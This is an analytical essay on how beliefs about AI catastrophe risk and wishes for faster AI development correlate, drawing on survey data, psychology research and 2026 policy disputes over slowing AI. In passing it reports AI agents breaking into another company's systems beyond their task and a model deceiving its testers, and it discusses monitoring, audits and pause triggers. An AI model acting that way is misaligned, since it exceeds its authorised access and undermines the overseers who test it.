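
Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how strongly they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

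Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

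These are the answers to his question about when we should build AGI:

| | Answers | As fast as possible | Soon | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 86 | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |
| Academics | 57 | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 14 | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Safety researchers | 8 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Others | 7 | 29% | 29% | 43% | 0% |

Field's chart gives the group sizes as 73, 18, 10 and 9, but his percentages don't fit those numbers. For example, no whole number of people out of 18 rounds to 36%, but five out of 14 does. The counts in the table fit all his percentages, and they make sense because only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

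The industry group looks much keener on speed than the academics, but that difference depends on very few people. Five of the 14 industry respondents (36%) wanted AGI as fast as possible. If two of them had answered differently, the figure would have been 21%, slightly below the academics'. Even if the 14 were a random sample of people in industry, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. The sample wasn't random, since people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

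Field writes that the link between desired timing and views on how serious the risk is was one of the strongest in his data, but the paper doesn't report that correlation, which would be the most useful one here. The appendix gives correlations between desired timing and only two of the nine statements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two answers rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Wanting AGI sooner had a correlation of 0.09 with agreeing that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and −0.04 with agreeing that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare. Neither differs significantly from zero.

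These two numbers don't show that low-risk beliefs and a wish for speed are unrelated. Judging by the significance levels Field reports, only about 82 people answered both questions. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.30. Thinking AGI is far away is also different from thinking it would be safe. A researcher who expects it in 2150 may see no reason to worry or hurry now.

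The closest thing to a cross-tabulation is a chart of average agreement with four of the statements, grouped by when people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the claim that we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. The gap is large and in the direction we would expect if confidence about control goes with wanting speed, but only six people answered "never".

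In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible. If these percentages also hold among the people who answered both questions, at least 28% of them held both views, which is more than half of those who wanted AGI that quickly.

Only 17% agreed that "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", so at least two-thirds of the people who wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible did not agree. People in industry, the group with the largest share wanting maximum speed, disagreed more strongly on average than safety researchers did, though both groups are tiny. But the statement combines two claims. Someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is well worth it would probably disagree, so the 17% doesn't measure how many researchers see a conflict between safety and speed.

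Field suggests that some people may doubt the risk because they haven't read the research on it. For example, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about *instrumental convergence*, the classic argument about power-seeking that Amodei dismisses. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risk (correlation −0.23). But it could be that worrying about AI leads people to read about it. In that case, teaching a sceptic the concept might not change his mind about the risk or about how fast AI should be developed.

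### Why low risk and speed might travel together

The most charitable explanation for why low-risk beliefs and pro-acceleration values go together is that low risk is a good reason to want speed. If so, people who come to see more danger should also want to slow down.

Another possibility is that people answer both questions based on a general feeling about AI. Psychologists call this the *affect heuristic*. When people have to judge something complicated, they often go by how much they like it and give answers that fit that feeling.

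In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit* (1994), Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic asked people to rate the risks and benefits of a range of activities and technologies. People who rated something as high in risk tended to rate it low in benefit, and this pattern was linked to whether they thought it was good or bad overall. The pattern is odd because actual risks and benefits often rise together. A powerful drug may both cure and harm more patients than a weak one, and few people keep using a technology that is dangerous and useless.

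Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested the explanation with two experiments in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). In the first, the inverse relationship was stronger when participants had to give their ratings under time pressure, which left them less chance to think. In the second, participants read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives that described either the benefit or the risk, but not both, as high or low. People who read that a technology was very useful tended to judge it safer, though they had read nothing new about its safety.

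If AI works the same way, a reader who finishes an essay about AI tutors and new medicines may lower her p(doom) without having learned anything about how to control AI, and a reader angry about what AI companies did to artists may raise his. Both would also change their minds about how fast AI should be developed. The two answers would then correlate in a survey, but little of that correlation would come from people reasoning from one answer to the other.

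The AI Impacts survey can't show whether the affect heuristic is at work. Researchers had to divide a total probability of 100% between good and bad outcomes, so anyone who raised one figure had to lower another. To look for the heuristic, we would have to ask separately how much good AI will do if it goes well and how likely it is to go badly.

People's views of a policy may also affect whether they believe in the risk it addresses. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this *solution aversion* in a 2014 paper of that name: people are more inclined to deny a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats in the United States read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of the Republicans accepted that temperatures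 would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the remedy relied on the free market and new green technology. The Democrats' belief hardly depended on the remedy.

Democrats can show the same pattern. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, about violent home break-ins, people who favoured strict gun control played down how common break-ins were when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws.

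For AI, the parallel would be an investor who hears that preventing extinction would require a worldwide ban on large training runs, and then finds the risk hard to believe in. Conversely, someone who has long wanted to break up the big technology companies may find it very easy to believe that their products could end the world. Either person might still be right about the risk.

None of these experiments was about AI or asked participants how fast a technology should develop. Participants rated familiar hazards or judged a temperature forecast. AI researchers also know far more about their subject than students know about food preservatives. That knowledge may protect them from the affect heuristic, although their careers and salaries depend on AI.

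The reading test in Field's survey was about AI. Three of his four texts warned about the dangers of new technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI. Readers became slightly more worried on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field thinks this may show how firmly people hold their views. But each text had only about 22 readers, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. He also reported how their beliefs changed but not how fast they wanted AI to develop.

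We could adapt Campbell and Kay's design to test whether people's feelings about a remedy influence their estimates of the risk. Half the participants would read that only a worldwide ban can prevent an AI catastrophe, and the other half that insurance and competition between companies can. Everyone would then estimate the chance of catastrophe *if nobody adopts the remedy*. Without that condition, a participant might sensibly give a lower figure after reading about insurance, because she thinks companies are more likely to buy it than governments are to agree on a ban. A large gap between the groups' conditional estimates would suggest that feelings about the remedy had influenced them.

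## How running the two together misleads debate and policy

Published arguments about AI sometimes treat how risky it is and how fast to build it as one question. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls the development of AI a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear". By then he has listed many benefits of AI, but he hasn't said what good or harm waiting a year would do. Ines agrees with him that AI is unlikely to kill us, but she voted for a slowdown because she thought an extra year would halve the small remaining risk.

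When someone goes from "it's safe" to "so hurry" without saying what a delay would do, we can ask for that missing step. Improve the News (2026) includes it in a short summary of the case against pausing. The summary begins with the claim that real machine-learning systems have already disproved the premises of the doomsday case, then adds that a pause "makes things more dangerous" because people need hands-on experience to build defences against misuse. We can check these claims separately, and the second could be true even if the first were false. Someone who feared AI would then still have a reason to oppose a pause.

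People who fear AI also skip steps in their arguments. When Amodei proposed new laws on 30 November, Representative Greg Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Hardly anyone wants an AI that people can't control, so people can easily agree with Casar before asking whether a ban would stop anyone from building one. If American developers stopped and less careful developers elsewhere carried on, the ban could raise the risk. Casar had little room to address this problem in a social media post, but supporters of the bill need an answer to it.

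The opposite mistake is to start from how good AI is and conclude that it must be safe. Andreessen complains that the old myths about dangerous inventions ignore "the far greater upside of most – all? – new technologies". The upside of fire is a good reason to put up with some house fires, but we can't use it to estimate how many houses will burn. To catch this mistake, we can ask whether we would see the same evidence if AI were both useful and dangerous. We would see excellent AI tutors and new medicines whether useful AI was safe or dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and our estimate of the risk should barely change.

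The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who thinks AI is very dangerous, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position", that careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei does write that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Mowshowitz is right that he asserts this more than he argues for it. But the strategy doesn't depend on it. Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. That could be true even if the risk were 60%, so we can't conclude that Amodei believes the risk is low because he needs to.

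### Judging a claim by who makes it

Andreessen says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". A reader who took this advice might discount a finding that a model had deceived its testers without looking at how they tested it. Someone worried about AI would make the same mistake by ignoring Belrose and Pope's argument about gradient descent because e/acc supporters liked it. Sam Marks did better by accepting part of the argument and explaining which danger it left open.

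It can still be useful to know who is sharing the evidence. Suppose researchers publish twenty careful studies, ten reassuring and ten alarming, and an accelerationist shares only the reassuring ones. Someone who relies on his posts will think the field is unanimous. She should look for the other ten studies, but the ones she has read are no less sound because he chose them or because accelerationists like the results.

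In his best-known argument about motives, Andreessen divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". Economists took the names from Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. In the AI debate, his Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors.

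Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. He says the big banks took over the process and have since grown much larger. If he is right about the banks, this is a serious warning about how AI laws might turn out, and a reason to write them so that large companies can't use them to keep out small ones. It has no bearing on whether AI will kill us, and Andreessen himself says that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

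Andreessen acknowledges that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that we should consider their arguments on the merits. But he soon returns to motives, suggesting that some of those who fear AI want to feel important, others are paid to be afraid, and the rest resemble a cult. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* objects that he tries to undermine his opponents' credibility instead of addressing the issue. Alan Jacobs, in his notes on Andreessen's essay, followed a link meant to show universities paying people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project that had looked for benefits as well as dangers, and had found many benefits.

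In 2026 people questioned the motives of companies that wanted to slow AI development. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models might not be the best sales pitch. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, said that Amodei's proposed laws would let the leading companies write the rules and keep others out. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office" (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Critics of the industry have long said that talk of superintelligence distracts people from underpaid workers and biased algorithms.

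We can ask whether a speaker is giving us an argument or asking us to take his word. If we instead ignored everyone with an interest in the answer, we would have to ignore Amodei, who runs an AI company, as well as Andreessen and Le Pogam, who make their money from startups. Le Pogam makes a good argument when he points out that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The argument would be just as good if one of Le Pogam's rivals had made it. But when Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, we can't verify the claim, and the company's interest in looking safe is a good reason to want an outsider to verify it.

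### Changing the claim under pressure

On 29 September President Trump promised never to "stifle" the growth of AI. Later that day he told reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. The promise is a value claim with no exceptions. Taken literally, it would hold even if AI had a 60% chance of killing everyone. His remark about regulation is a claim that existing law can deal with the dangers, which is much easier to defend.

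Trump may well believe both. The problem arises if a supporter answers an attack on the "never" by saying that the FBI can handle AI crime. If that's the reason for the promise, the promise should lapse when the FBI can't handle it. Philosophers call this kind of retreat a *motte-and-bailey* argument, after a type of castle whose owners farmed the open land (the bailey) and withdrew to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked.

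We can stop the retreat from the bold claim to the modest one by asking whether the speaker would keep the bold claim if the modest one were false. A supporter who says "then of course we'd need new laws" has given up the "never" in the bold claim and holds a low-risk belief. One who says "we'd still go ahead" holds the pro-acceleration value and has to defend it without appealing to the FBI.

People who want a slowdown can retreat in the same way. Someone might say that AI development must stop because extinction is near, and then, when a critic asks for evidence, say that she only wants companies to be more careful. Hardly anyone is against being careful, so the critic has nothing left to dispute. But if she later calls for a stop again, she still needs to provide evidence that extinction is near.

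### Reading a belief off a policy

Some people fear AI but build it anyway, and Andreessen advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of Robert Oppenheimer's remorse about the atomic bomb that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. On this view, AI developers talk about extinction because it makes their work sound important.

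That may be true of some of them. But, as we saw with Anthropic, someone can keep building AI because he thinks the risk would be higher if he stopped. So the fact that someone builds AI doesn't show whether he thinks it's harmless or is frightened of his competitors. By Andreessen's own test, the events of 2026 also count in favour of the developers' sincerity. Amodei delayed his next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

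The label "accelerationist" can come from the same kind of guess. The summary published with *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) calls Mark Zuckerberg "an AI accelerationist" and presents him as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. He did oppose one, but he also wants companies to spend most of their computing power on products rather than on "racing towards recursive self-improvement", according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). Recursive self-improvement may be the fastest route to more advanced AI, so someone who wanted speed at any risk would be unlikely to reject it.

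People worried about AI also read too much into support for a policy. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi concluded that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and "are terrified of what might happen next". The letter expresses concern about such a speed-up, but a person can ask for better ways to slow AI while thinking that a catastrophe is unlikely. We would have to ask the signatories how likely they think one is.

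### What seven policies assume

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a package of laws, which Mynavi News describes in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The package includes the mandatory testing, the evaluators inside companies and the 60-to-90-day wait described earlier. Developers of the most capable models would also have to assess the risks before training, using or releasing one, and disclose serious incidents. Officials could stop the training or use of a model whose safety didn't match its capabilities.

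We can accept some parts of the package and reject others, because they depend on different claims. The table adds three other measures that governments might consider. Its low-risk believer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and has no special attachment to speed. Its risk-accepting accelerationist puts the chance at 20%, as Karl does, and badly wants what AI could bring.

| Measure | What it assumes about risk | What it assumes about effects | Value behind it | Low-risk believer | Risk-accepting accelerationist |
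| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Small failures can warn us of larger ones | Others learn from the reports | Shared lessons matter more than company secrets | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Companies may miss or hide faults | Outsiders find them in time | Safety is worth some expense | Yes | Yes, if they work quickly |
| Liability | AI may harm people who can sue | Companies take more care if they have to pay | Whoever causes harm should pay for it | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't slow AI much |
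| Conditional pause | The risk may pass some limit | Officials recognise the signs, and pausing helps | Some risks are too high | Yes, if false alarms are rare | Only with a high limit |
| General slowdown | There is already enough risk to be worth reducing | Delay removes more danger than it adds | Extra safety outweighs the lost benefits | Only if delay works well, as Ines expects | Only if delay works extremely well |
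| Subsidies | Extra speed adds little risk, or an acceptable amount | Public money brings benefits sooner | The benefits are worth the taxes | Perhaps | Usually |
| Bar on state regulation | State laws would prevent little harm that national law misses | One set of rules works better than fifty | Uniform rules matter more than local choice | Depends on the national rules | Usually, unless national rules are stricter |

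Supporting incident reporting requires the fewest assumptions. Someone who believes the risk is low should expect reassuring reports, and an accelerationist loses hardly any time by having companies write them. If companies also reported how many hours their agents had run without trouble, we could finally calculate whether serious incidents were becoming rarer.

People who think the risk from AI is low should also have less to lose by agreeing to a conditional pause, because they think it's less likely to be triggered. Suppose a law would stop the training of stronger models for a year if models in public use, with every safeguard on, repeatedly broke out of their limits. Someone who thinks there's a 2% chance of this should expect an average delay of about a week, while someone who thinks the chance is 60% should expect about seven months.

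If she still objects, she may not trust the officials. A further 20% chance that they would order a pause by mistake would raise the average delay to about two and a half months. We could partly meet that reasonable objection by writing clearer conditions into the law, but an unconditional accelerationist would reject even a perfectly run pause.

Each waiting period that Amodei wants would slow development a little. Suppose a 75-day wait postponed AI's benefits by the same amount, about a fifth of a year. Ines accepted a year's delay to cut the risk by half a percentage point, so at the same rate she would accept the wait for a cut of a tenth of a point. Karl refused a year's delay for a cut of one point, so he would want more than a fifth of a point. If researchers used each wait to lower the risk by half a point, Ines and Karl could both vote for it, though they voted differently on the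 year's delay.

Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. If we value a life at $10 million, a 1% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of $800 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and nobody would be left to sue it. Liability therefore gives a company a good reason to stop its agents from breaking into other companies, but much too weak a reason to avoid extinction. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside the new laws, so that a careless company couldn't escape it by showing that it had followed the rules.

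Believing that AI is low-risk isn't enough to justify subsidizing it. Toothbrushes are very safe, and governments don't usually subsidize them. A supporter of subsidies also has to show that companies would invest too little without public money, which seems doubtful for AI at the moment.

The case for barring states from passing their own AI laws depends mostly on what replaces those laws. Someone worried about AI risk might accept the ban if Congress also passed strict national rules, while an accelerationist might reject it because of those rules. Amodei wants strong national rules, but as a minimum that leaves states free to go further in many areas.

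### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Most of these measures came up between July and September 2026, when AI companies and the White House argued about how fast to go. It began with the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. In September came an essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then a reply from Zuckerberg, Trump's promise and a White House accord. We can split each of them into its parts:

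| Statement | Probability | Effect of slowing | Values | Policy | Left unsaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter | Not stated | Not stated | It's worth being able to slow down | Build the tools for a coordinated slowdown | When to use them |
| Amodei | Agents may be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | AI's benefits matter, but so does caution | Outside evaluators, then limits among democracies, then worldwide | How much "greatly" means |
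| Zuckerberg | Not stated | A law that delayed releases could cost America its lead | Spread power widely | Each company sets its own pace | What protects people who aren't customers |
| Trump | Not stated | China could catch up | Growth and winning | Existing law and self-regulation | What danger would change his mind |
| White House accord | Not stated | Not stated | Companies are responsible for safety | Voluntary controls and audits | When a company must stop |

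According to Willison (2026), who counted 1,324 signatures by early August, the employees' letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) misreported this as a call for the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more accurately that the employees wanted tools to slow it down if that ever became necessary. Even Mowshowitz, who would go further, pointed out that they weren't asking anyone to change speed yet.

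The difference matters because people who disagree about almost everything else could sign such a letter. Ines, who puts the risk at 1%, could sign it as insurance. Joseph, who thinks a delay now would achieve nothing, could sign in case researchers later found a good use for one. Karl might refuse if he thought a government able to impose a delay would do so too quickly. If a journalist reports the letter as a call for a slowdown, some of these people lose their reason for signing.

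The letter asks for tools partly because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. An AI company may want everyone to slow down but still speed up because it expects its rivals to. If so, we can't tell from its speed how dangerous it thinks AI is, or how much danger it would accept.

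Amodei gives the fullest argument of the five, because he explains what the extra time would be for. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He also takes the harm of delay seriously, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

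We still need to know how much Amodei expects a delay to reduce the risk. By the count of lives we used for Barnett's trades, about 124 million people would die because of a two-year delay if AI would otherwise have prevented every death. To be worth it, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.6 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might easily expect a reduction that large. Belrose and Pope put it at 1%, so on this count a two-year delay wouldn't be worth it for them even if it removed the risk entirely. They could accept everything Amodei says about the value of studying current models and still reject his policy.

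Zuckerberg replied that companies already have good reasons to make AI safe, because customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety without asking anyone else to wait. The argument from customers is reasonable for harms that customers notice. But Hugging Face hadn't given OpenAI's agents the task they were doing when they broke into its systems, and a customer might be happy with an agent that finished the job by harming a stranger. Zuckerberg would have to rely on liability for those cases, and liability is weakest for the largest harms.

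In August Zuckerberg had written that any policy that slowed the release of American models, even by a month, could seriously damage American leadership, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. He could reconcile this with his pride in delaying Muse for several months by explaining that other American companies kept the lead while Meta waited, whereas a law would hold them all back. On that reasoning, he objects to America waiting while China doesn't, so his objection wouldn't apply to an agreement that China joined and kept, which is the third step of Amodei's plan.

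Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He later said there would probably be no "second place" (Mint, *Trump’s AI game plan*). Winning is valuable only if the winner can control what it has built. If the first superintelligence escaped from an American company, having beaten a Chinese company to it would be of little benefit. So Trump's argument needs either a low-risk belief or a claim that America would build AI more safely than China, and he gave neither in these remarks.

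On the day he made his promise, Trump also signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their promise that their models wouldn't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and a statement that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as AI develops.

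Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg and Trump didn't, but all three could sign because the accord calls for controls and audits, which hardly depend on how dangerous AI is or how fast it should go. They left the harder questions for later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Its four layers of control also don't include a level of danger at which a company has to stop. After a bad audit, one company could halt training while another fixed the fault and carried on, and both would have kept their promises.

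By the end of November the argument had moved on to what the law should require. A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI also suggested measuring the pace of progress by how well new models predict text, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Limiting how capable AI may become is different from limiting how quickly it gets there. Someone who thinks AI is safe up to a point and deadly beyond it could want to reach the limit as fast as possible and then stop.

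Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", which are two separate objections. He thinks it's infeasible partly because authoritarian states might carry on, and undesirable because he values AI's benefits and believes that people can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, "we would stop". So he has some risk threshold, though he doesn't put a number on it. An international agreement that China kept for several years would weaken his first objection. To answer the second, Casar would have to persuade him that nobody can make superintelligence safe enough, and the two would need to agree on what counts as safe enough.
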